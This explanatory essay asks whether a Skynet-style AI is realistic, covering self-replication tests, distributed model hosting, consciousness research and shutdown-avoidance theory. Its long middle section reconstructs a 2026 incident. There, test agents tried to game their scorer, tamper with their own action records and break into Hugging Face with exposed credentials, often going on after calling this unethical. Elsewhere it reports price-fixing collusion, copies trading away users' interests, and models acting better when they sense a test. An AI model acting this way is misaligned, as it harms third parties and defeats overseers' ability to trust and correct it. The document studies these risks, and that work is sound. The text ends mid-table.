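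Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. The 81% therefore refers to Claude installing Qwen, not copying itself. According to tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*, Qwen models instructed to copy themselves succeeded in 19% to 33% of attempts. After a single instruction, one of them spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

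Palisade had deliberately given the target computers weak security, and the agents knew where to find them. According to Highload's *За 12 годин — 13 000 копій*, agents in the real world would have to search for vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips, and modern defences would stop most attempts. Palisade also built a simulator in which one agent becomes 13,000 in 12 hours, but presents this as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

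AISI had earlier split self-replication into separate tasks and tested seven leading models on them in 2025. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but they struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them. AISI cautions that even a model that passed every task might not manage the whole process. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the institute's results as coming from "controlled tests, not real-world use".

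Palisade's later results show that models have become much better at copying themselves, but there is less evidence that they can keep control of the computers they break into. An owner who notices an intruder can disconnect the computer, change the passwords and reinstall the software. To stay, an AI has to avoid detection or get back in faster than people can remove it. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but they scored almost the same on evasion (52% and 51%).

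Many owners never notice unauthorized software on their televisions or security cameras, because few of them check. An AI might therefore keep control of millions of neglected devices for months but lose access to banks and power companies within hours.

### Could an AI live on ordinary computers?

Today's leading models are too big to live on ordinary computers around the world, as Skynet does in *Terminator 3*.

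To run a model at a useful speed, a computer needs the weights in its working memory. The leading companies keep the sizes of their models secret, but some models with published weights have about a trillion weights, which take up roughly 1,000 gigabytes. A typical home computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, and even an expensive graphics card for games has about 32. A single copy would fill the memory of more than 60 home computers. Storing each weight less precisely could halve the number of computers needed, though this usually reduces quality somewhat. Sending the copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 22 hours.

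A model can be split among many computers. Each machine holds part of the model, does its share of the calculation and sends the result to the machine with the next part. But the machines have to repeat this for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, and home connections are many thousands of times slower than the links between chips in a data centre. People also switch off their home computers, and one missing part stops the whole model unless another machine has a copy of it.

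Anthropic tried a small version of this in a study published in October. Its researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion weights among them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, according to Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. At the speed of the TV boxes, that many tokens would take nearly six years. This comparison is rough. The run could be shorter because models read text faster than they write it and much of an agent's work is reading, but a much smaller model would probably also need more tries, which would lengthen it.

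John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the idea of a model that keeps appearing on new systems "completely unrealistic". He argues that current smart models need massive data centres and that very few computers can host them, as Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* reports.

### Smaller models and stolen computers

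Thickstun's argument is strong against the film's version of Skynet, but an AI could cause trouble without being a leading model or running on machines in people's homes.

Anthropic found that small models, with 30 billion weights or fewer, could do many of the tasks that self-replication requires, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. In another experiment, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, spread a smaller model across a network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Anthropic had made the devices easy to get into, and the larger model did the hacking, so the experiment doesn't show a small model spreading by itself. Anthropic estimated that small models could do this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

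Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called the study an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He was right that running a model on cheap televisions isn't a crisis in itself. But a small model that spread like a worm would be a nuisance that nobody could stop from a single point, and it could search for new ways into machines, whereas Slammer had only one.

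More capable models will also become available for anyone to download. In July, AISI found that the best models with published weights were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Haigh expects models with published weights to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Once people have downloaded the weights, no company can withdraw them. But models that capable are likely to be large, so whoever runs them will still need data-centre hardware.

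An AI could rent that hardware. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of new technologies, points out that an AI running on a cloud provider's computers would be outside its developer's control. It could pay with money it had obtained online, or run at an unwitting customer's expense. AISI's finding that models are good at obtaining computing power makes the first step, getting the hardware, believable.

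People have already used stolen capacity in a similar way. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon's security researchers observed a campaign in which attackers stole access keys to AI services and used them to run the AI that searched for more keys. Those models stayed in their providers' data centres, though, so a provider could cut off the attackers by cancelling the keys. To escape its developer completely, an AI would need its own weights and somewhere to run them, and companies guard the weights of their best models closely.

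A takeover of the whole internet would also take an enormous amount of computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. If attacking each real network took as long and cost as much, attacking a million would cost $168 million, and doing it within a week would require about 92,000 sessions running at once. A botnet of televisions would have far too little computing power for this. A leading AI company probably has enough, but an AI that used it secretly would have to hide the activity from the people who run the data centre and pay for its electricity.

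### Operating the machines

Taking control of a computer doesn't necessarily give an attacker useful control of the equipment attached to it. Power stations, waterworks and factories use industrial controllers, which are small computers that read sensors and operate valves, motors and switches. The same command might open a drain in one plant and stop a pump in another, so an attacker has to learn how each plant works.

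Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, shows how specialised a cyberattack on physical equipment can be. It infected about 100,000 computers, but its makers designed it to sabotage the machines that enriched uranium at one site in Iran. Almost everywhere else, it spread without damaging any equipment. Stuxnet also shows the risk of relying too much on isolation, because it could spread on USB drives to computers with no internet connection.

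AI models have had some success attacking industrial systems in simulation. AISI's Cooling Tower range tests a seven-step attack on one. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office computers it had to pass through first. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May. Like The Last Ones, this range had no defenders. It was also a single small system, so success on it doesn't show that a model could run a national power grid.

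Real attacks on power grids have caused short blackouts. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies used the companies' own control systems to disconnect dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. Workers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A year later, malicious software sent the disconnect commands automatically and cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

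Unlike these attackers, who only wanted to turn the power off, Skynet would have to keep it on, since its own computers and factories need electricity. That means matching supply to demand from second to second, bringing in fuel, and replacing broken equipment. Hacking alone can't do this work, which also requires people or robots on site. Threats or payments might persuade some people to help, but a grid needs thousands of cooperative workers.

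The people who run these systems also practise defending them. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes a working power generation system, with nearly 70 industrial devices, that trainers built for this year's Locked Shields, an annual NATO exercise. Sixteen teams had to keep the electricity flowing under live attack. If a team made a mistake, turbines slowed down or breakers opened.

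### Many machines, but not all

To take over every machine, an AI would have to break into even the best-defended ones, whereas a criminal can choose the weakest targets. It would also have to keep overcoming their defenses after the owners knew about the attack. The best-defended machines run different software, and some have no internet connection. States take particular care to isolate the systems that control nuclear weapons.

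A large attack also shows defenders how it works, and a software company can then send out an update that closes the same hole on millions of computers. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests that defenders use AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate attacks, and automate the response. A company like Google can do all of this quickly, but schools, hospitals and water treatment plants may need years, and an AI that spread in the meantime would find many of them still vulnerable.

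Shared suppliers are the main weakness in this argument, because one supplier may have trusted access to a huge number of otherwise different organisations. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and staff had to repair many of the computers one at a time. An AI that gained control of such a supplier could do similar damage on purpose, even if it couldn't reach most Windows machines.

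## Could many AI agents become one conscious mind?

AI agents can work together on a large scale, but nothing they have done so far required them to be one mind. In the largest known case, agents divided up the work, got in each other's way, confused one another's identities and had to persuade each other to take on risky jobs. No existing test can settle the separate question of whether any AI system has experiences. An AI could be as dangerous as Skynet without being conscious or part of a group mind.

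### Copies, teams and a single mind

Copies of one model have the same general knowledge and the same tendencies to respond in certain ways, because both come from the weights. But each copy has its own context. A copy that has spent a day on one company's accounts has details in its context that a new copy lacks, and the two may have opposite instructions.

Copies of an AI model can work as a team by exchanging messages. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a simple arrangement in which a lead agent plans a search and creates other agents to look for information in parallel. Each agent still has its own context, and its findings reach another agent only if they are passed on.

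A group mind would have common goals and a memory open to every part. A developer could move toward this by training a model on the records of thousands of its agents' sessions, then giving every agent the new weights. Each agent would learn from the others' work, but only in batches, perhaps weeks apart.

### The Hugging Face attack

The nearest real case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which people soon nicknamed "Skynet Day" (Kellman and Bahr, 2026, *James Cameron tried to warn us*). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. The records include the agents' chains of thought, the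 text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some noticed that they could create folders there whose names other agents could read.

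On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and created a folder, using the folder's name to ask for ideas. Other agents replied through folder names too, creating a makeshift message board. One agent's chain of thought on finding the board begins "OH MY GOD!" Three hours after the first folder was created, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

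Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which let them calculate the right answer to any task. They could have submitted those answers for full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scoring program would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag without solving the task as intended. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up.

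About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a compressed file of notes. The new agent, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had them remove part of its name, became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. PHASEONE[big] set three lines of research: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the record of the agents' own actions, and tampering with the scoring.

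The attack grew out of this research. Hugging Face stored data from earlier runs of similar tests, which might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent named 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet, and early the next morning it found a way to read files on one of the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it for the others. By noon hundreds of agents were switching to the attack, and in the afternoon an agent named JAN183411 ran its own code on Hugging Face's machines. It and a few others then coordinated the work by dividing the agents into "lanes", each working on one part of the intrusion. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

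Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol.

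### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the findings suggests hostility to people. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited access to the scorer, or information about it, as a reason for joining, and information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%. Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts was mentioned by 89, while only 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group.

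Agents often wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but they nearly always carried on. One gave as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". These chains of thought, which the investigators read in August, contradict Fortune (2026), which had reported in July that the AI hadn't known it was hacking. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part at all, and none that tried to alert a human.

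Some agents did set limits on what they would do. One that had found a way to send email considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent, 38148c, vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person. The same agent had found the stolen credentials and made it possible to get into Hugging Face's server.

The evidence about motives has weaknesses. The records were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, although Sol was one of the models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators didn't have time to check the motive counts in detail, and a chain of thought doesn't necessarily give the real cause of an action. But the agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion. They already had the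 answers, so stealing answers would have gained them little, and they had been working on the scorer for two days before the attack.

### How much like a group mind?

The agents came closest to a group mind in their willingness to help each other. Many research projects on the board required an agent to risk its own task. For example, an agent might crash its own target program to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If the experiment failed, that agent had almost no chance of passing. Agents volunteered for such jobs, and the investigators didn't notice any that accepted the group's help but avoided shared work. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in some settings, which may explain why they helped each other.

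Still, each agent kept its own task in view, and the group often had to persuade it. A single mind with one set of goals wouldn't have to bargain with its parts. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen a flag by the wrong route and so expected to fail anyway. Agent KAM1196A promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". Agent 49903 invented a way to send back information about the scorer and set it up for its own submission, but deleted it after deciding that the risk to its task was too great.

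The message board was a limited form of shared memory, because an agent had to find and read a message before it could use what another had learned. By the second day the list of messages took up 14 megabytes, and agents began to set up personal mailboxes to avoid searching through it. At least two invented the mailbox independently. One of them then tried to post in another agent's mailbox, which didn't exist because the idea hadn't spread yet. But agents often understood very short messages that would have baffled an outsider. The investigators suggest that this was because most of the agents were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Shared weights may therefore partly substitute for shared memory.

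The agents also had trouble keeping track of who was who. On 13 July, one admitted it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so others could check who had written them. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

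No agent was in overall command, either. PHASEONE[big] ran much of the early research but wasn't a main coordinator of the attack, and it seemed to lose interest when its idea about Hugging Face failed. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to control shared resources, with mixed success. When the agent in charge of one shared file went quiet, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and uploaded a backup. The first agent thanked it when it returned. In another case, an agent invited vetoes on a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead.

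In all these respects the agents were more like a large, hastily assembled organisation than a mind. Their methods outlasted the agents that devised them, and a later wave of agents found the board and started signing messages too. Organisations can also achieve things that none of their members could, and the investigators think some of the group's technical advances were beyond any single agent of similar ability, however long it ran.

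### Other experiments with groups of agents

The attackers' problem suited a large group of agents, since hundreds of them could each try something different. Controlled experiments suggest that a team's performance depends heavily on whether the task can be divided this way. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, team and task. A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Agents in a team use part of their computing budget to read and write messages, and each handover can lose details that the next step needs.

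*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) found similar problems in seven systems built from teams of agents. The systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. Some agents ignored what their teammates told them, and others withheld information their teammates needed. The models in both studies are now at least a year old, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that newer ones cooperate better.

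Agents with identical weights don't necessarily share a purpose. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) in which three identical copies of Claude had contradictory tasks on the same server. The copies reached a truce, but at their users' expense. Skynet's machines never have this problem because they all serve one commander, whereas real agents usually work for different people.

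Agents can also collude without being told to. In early 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put several models in charge of competing simulated vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices, which allowed each of them to earn more. They were different models with different owners, so neither a common mind nor common weights can explain the cartel.

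### "In a microsecond"

Reese's claim that Skynet decided humanity's fate "in a microsecond" can't be true of a worldwide network. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, and a signal in an optical fibre only about 200. For two computers on opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres apart, one message takes at least

20,000 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.1 s

A long-distance message takes 100,000 microseconds to arrive, and a reply takes just as long. Within one building, signals arrive quickly enough, but the calculation is too slow, because a language model that writes 100 tokens a second needs 10,000 microseconds for each token.

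A single chip could apply a rule in a microsecond, since a modern processor runs a few thousand steps in that time. Skynet might have prepared its plan in advance and only had to check that someone was trying to shut it down. In that case, the check would only have triggered the plan, and Skynet would have done the thinking earlier.

None of this would give people much time. Signals would take 200 seconds to carry a thousand rounds of questions and answers across the world. Real agents are slower because they have to read, write and try things out. The Hugging Face agents started their attack about two and a half days after the first message on their board, and most of them had joined a few hours later.

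The delay also doesn't rule out a worldwide mind that thinks slowly. A person needs roughly a third of a second before they can report having seen something, so a tenth of a second between continents isn't hopelessly long. The small amount of information the agents exchange is a bigger obstacle. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, while the 1,200 agents together posted about ten messages and files a minute.

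### Can a model tell what it is?

The films' plot requires self-awareness only in the limited sense that a system can represent itself, and researchers can test for this ability without asking whether the system feels anything.

In *Me, Myself, and AI*, Laine and colleagues (2024) asked 16 language models more than 13,000 questions. Some covered facts about the model, such as what kind of thing it is and what it can affect in the outside world. Others required the model to predict its own output or work out whether a prompt came from a test or a real user. Every model beat chance, but even the best fell well short of the human comparison scores on some tasks.

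Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. They measured how often a model gave a higher likelihood to a test transcript than to one from real use. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

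Models also mention being tested without being asked. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from one set of safety tests. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results make it look safer than it is.

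The Hugging Face agents had a more developed form of this ability. They knew which test they were in, had read about its design, and planned around a scorer they had never seen. They were wrong about the scorer, which shows that a model can act for days on a detailed but partly false picture of its situation.

Some evidence also suggests that models can detect their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's calculations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept about 20% of the time, and it hardly ever reported an inserted concept when there was none. The ability is unreliable, but imitation of human writing doesn't easily explain it, because nothing in the text of the conversation indicated which concept had been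 inserted.

### Could an AI have experiences?

A system could pass all of these tests and have no experiences. Asking it whether it has them doesn't help much, because language models learn from text in which people often describe their feelings. The agent that wrote "OH MY GOD!" may have felt excitement or may only have produced what a person would write at such a moment.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that relies less on what a system says. It drew on several leading scientific theories of human consciousness to derive 14 properties, each of which a conscious system should have if the theory behind it is right. It then checked AI systems for these properties, treating a system with more of them as a better candidate for consciousness. It concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, but found no obvious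 technical barrier to building one.

Several of the properties come from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that run unconsciously and in parallel. They compete to put information into a workspace that can hold only a little at a time. The workspace broadcasts this information to all the other processes, so that the person can remember it, talk about it and plan with it. On this view, being conscious of something means having it in the workspace.

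Butlin and colleagues found only a weak case for such a workspace in language models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, arguing that the internal patterns a model can put into words act as a global workspace. If they are right, language models have a central part of what one leading theory of consciousness requires, even though nobody designed them to have it.

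How much this raises the chance that models are conscious depends on whether global workspace theory is right, which is contested. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large experiment on 256 people that tested it against integrated information theory. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions beforehand, and the results contradicted some important predictions of each. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran. Other researchers believe that consciousness depends on a living body that has to keep itself alive. On either view, a workspace in software would have no bearing on whether a model is conscious.

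Butlin and colleagues also assume, as a working hypothesis, that the right kind of calculation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. Even if this is true, the theories they use were designed to explain which brain processes are conscious in people, and don't specify how complex or brain-like another system has to be. A student could write a short program in which a few routines compete to post a message that all the others then read. It would fit a loose description of a global workspace, but hardly anyone would call it conscious. The workspace finding is therefore a reason to take the possibility of a conscious model more seriously, but it can't show that a model has experiences.

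The same theory can be applied to a group. Baars drew partly on AI programs of the 1970s in which specialist routines cooperated by writing on a shared "blackboard", and the Hugging Face message board worked similarly. But a global workspace holds little information at a time and sends it to every part of the system, whereas the board held tens of thousands of messages and each agent chose which ones to read. By the theory's standard, the group is a poor candidate for consciousness, and a single model is a better one.

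The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that group consciousness is harder to dismiss than it seems. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), he points out that a country takes in information, represents itself, pursues goals and coordinates its responses through an enormous number of exchanges among its members. If matter organised this way is conscious in an animal, it is hard to say why it isn't in a country. Most people take this conclusion as a sign that a premise is wrong. But anyone who believes a network of AI agents could become conscious through its organisation alone needs to explain why a large company isn't conscious already.

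### Why danger doesn't depend on consciousness

To plan something harmful, a system needs a goal and enough competence to pursue it. Having a goal here means choosing actions that bring some result closer and trying another way when something blocks them. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, and it can beat a world champion without enjoying the win. The Hugging Face agents had a goal and changed their methods whenever one failed, and the company had the same damage to repair whether or not the agents felt anything.

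Experts who disagree about the danger of AI seem to argue mostly about questions other than whether it is conscious. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. The guests include Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The two differ on how fast AI will become more capable and on whether people could recover from a failure. They could settle both points without knowing whether the systems are conscious.

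The best reply is that consciousness might affect what a system wants, and so be one source of dangerous goals. In animals, pain seems to change behaviour well beyond the action that caused it. A burned animal avoids the fire, guards the wound and stays wary of similar places. If an AI had unpleasant experiences, it might likewise come to avoid whatever caused them, in every task and even against its instructions. It would then have an interest that nobody had trained into it, and its developers might fail to predict its behaviour from its training tasks.

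This is possible, but training could produce an equally broad aversion in a system that feels nothing, and a system can also avoid shutdown because it couldn't finish its task if switched off. KAM1196A, the agent that delayed its promised experiment, wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget. It may have felt reluctant, or it may have reproduced the way people write about such choices. Either way, it hesitated and then seems to have gone ahead, and anyone trying to predict the next agent's behaviour can study that hesitation without knowing which explanation is right.

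The question of consciousness could matter more for the people in charge of a system, who might hesitate to switch it off if they believed it could suffer, even if they were wrong.

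## Would a real AI fight being switched off and treat people as a threat?

Some AI models have avoided being switched off in tests, usually to finish a task and usually when their instructions left it unclear whether they should stop. Theory also gives reasons to expect a system with goals to try to keep running. But Skynet goes much further by deciding to kill everyone, and neither the tests nor the theory supports that step without strong extra assumptions.

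### Skynet doesn't hate people

People who worry about AI often reject the comparison with Skynet because they remember it as a machine that hates humanity. On a podcast in March 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper called it ridiculous to imagine robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity". In 2018 the writer Sam Harris used the Terminator to illustrate the "cartoon fear" that AIs will become "spontaneously malicious". His guest Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, agreed that nobody on his side of the debate expects computers to start wanting to harm people for no reason.

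skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, answers that the films contain no such hatred. In the first film, Skynet sees all people as a threat. In the second, it fights back when its operators try to pull the plug. Both are acts of self-preservation. skluug suspects that the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine makes a speech comparing humanity to a plague. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is closer to Skynet. It turns on the crew after they discuss shutting it down, which it takes to be a danger to the mission.

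skluug is right about the finished films, although Cameron's 1982 outline did give the computer contempt for people. Piper, Harris and Yudkowsky were describing the real worry accurately and the films inaccurately. The mistake matters because Skynet's motive is one of the more realistic things about it.

The films never explain why Skynet wants to survive. HAL has a mission to complete, but nobody in the first two films mentions anything Skynet is trying to achieve by staying on.

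### Staying on as a means to an end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and stop anyone from altering their goals. He expected these "drives" to appear in systems with almost any goal, including harmless ones, "unless explicitly counteracted".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that an agent with a goal extending into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent is still running later. The agent therefore has a reason to keep running now, even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody would say that most people have a drive to file their tax returns, for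 example, even though they do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

The argument is more complicated for software because programs can be copied. Bostrom points out that such an agent may care much less about any one copy than about preserving its goal. On his reasoning, an AI might accept being switched off if another copy would carry on, yet resist retraining that left it running with a different goal. So an AI could resist shutdown and retraining for the same reason, to preserve its goal.

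The same reasoning can lead an AI to treat people as a threat, since they can switch it off or change its goal. Bostrom adds that people are also physical resources. But he concludes that an AI whose sole goal was to calculate digits of pi would turn on humanity only if it expected to get more digits that way than by cooperating.

### The mathematics of keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument some of the mathematics it had long lacked. The paper studies an agent that moves between a finite number of situations, called states, and follows whatever plan earns the most reward. A reward function lists how much each state is worth to the agent. Turner and colleagues asked which actions are best under most reward functions, without assuming a particular one.

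A stripped-down example shows why shutdown does badly. Suppose a very patient agent can be switched off for good or can settle permanently in any one of *n* other states. Take any reward function under which being off is best. Swap the value of "off" with the value of one of the other states, and staying on becomes best. There are *n* such swaps, so each reward function that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that don't. If they are all equally likely,

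P(shutdown is best) = 1 / (n + 1)

With three other states the chance is 25%, and with 999 it is 0.1%. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that the agent tends to prefer whichever choice leaves it more options. In their example, the video game *Pac-Man*, dying leads to a single final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

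The theorem covers agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are rarely like this and that trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture, but do not prove, that an agent would gather resources at everyone else's expense, and their mathematics doesn't establish when power-seeking would harm people.

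Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two extensions, one by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli to a much wider class of decision-makers, and one by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár to goals that an agent has learned in training. It also says that it is an open empirical question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable, and that Turner has since argued that trained systems don't generally optimise reward. A model rewarded for solving maths problems may have acquired a strong habit of solving them without having any goal, including reward, that it would protect.

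### Do clever machines want to dominate?

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the best-known case against this worry in their 2019 article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that evolution gave animals an instinct to survive, and gave some social species a wish to dominate others. AI systems didn't evolve this way, so they will have no such wishes unless someone builds them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that being intelligent is different from wanting something, and that people who fear a power-hungry AI are projecting human psychology onto machines.

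Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate. His orthogonality thesis states that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But he denies that a machine needs a survival instinct to protect itself. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Even without a fear of death, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off if it understands that this would stop it. So LeCun and Pinker give good reason to doubt that a machine would long to rule, but they don't explain why it wouldn't see its off switch as an obstacle to its goal.

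A better criticism is that an agent can have more than one goal. The philosopher David Thorstad uses himself as an example. More money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that anyone who predicts an AI would ruin humanity to gain power must show both that power would be useful to the AI and that it would care so little about everything else that it would accept that outcome.

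Developers sometimes give a system the wrong goal by accident. In one experiment, a simulated gardener earned reward for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such accidents mostly happen to very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

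What a model says in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do as an agent, though. The Hugging Face agents sometimes called their attack unethical but carried on.

Thorstad's criticism of the theorems is harder to answer. He imagines adding Dreamland to the agent's world, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. In the example above, an agent with 999 ways to stay on would almost never choose to be off. If a Dreamland of 9,000 states replaces "off", the same counting gives a 90% chance that the agent goes there. If the counting is a good guide to behaviour, developers can easily make an agent harmless. If it isn't, because any sensible agent would see Dreamland as much the same as being off, then counting states doesn't show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

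The extension to learned goals assumes instead that every goal consistent with an agent's training is equally likely, however strangely it would make the agent behave in other situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this to supposing that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes might be as likely as not to steal an albino one. The assumption is much too pessimistic about language models, which apply much of what they learn to new cases. But they do so imperfectly, and developers may give them little practice with requests to shut down.

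Other philosophers have examined how much of the thesis is true. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards leaving less to chance and keeping the desires it has. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that there is some truth in the thesis but that it may predict little, because often nobody can tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which covers Skynet but not a model solving maths problems in a data centre.

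### The off-switch game

If a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to protect its off switch, one remedy is to make it less sure of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this remedy for a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

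Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −5, while the human knows which value is correct.

| The robot's choice | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
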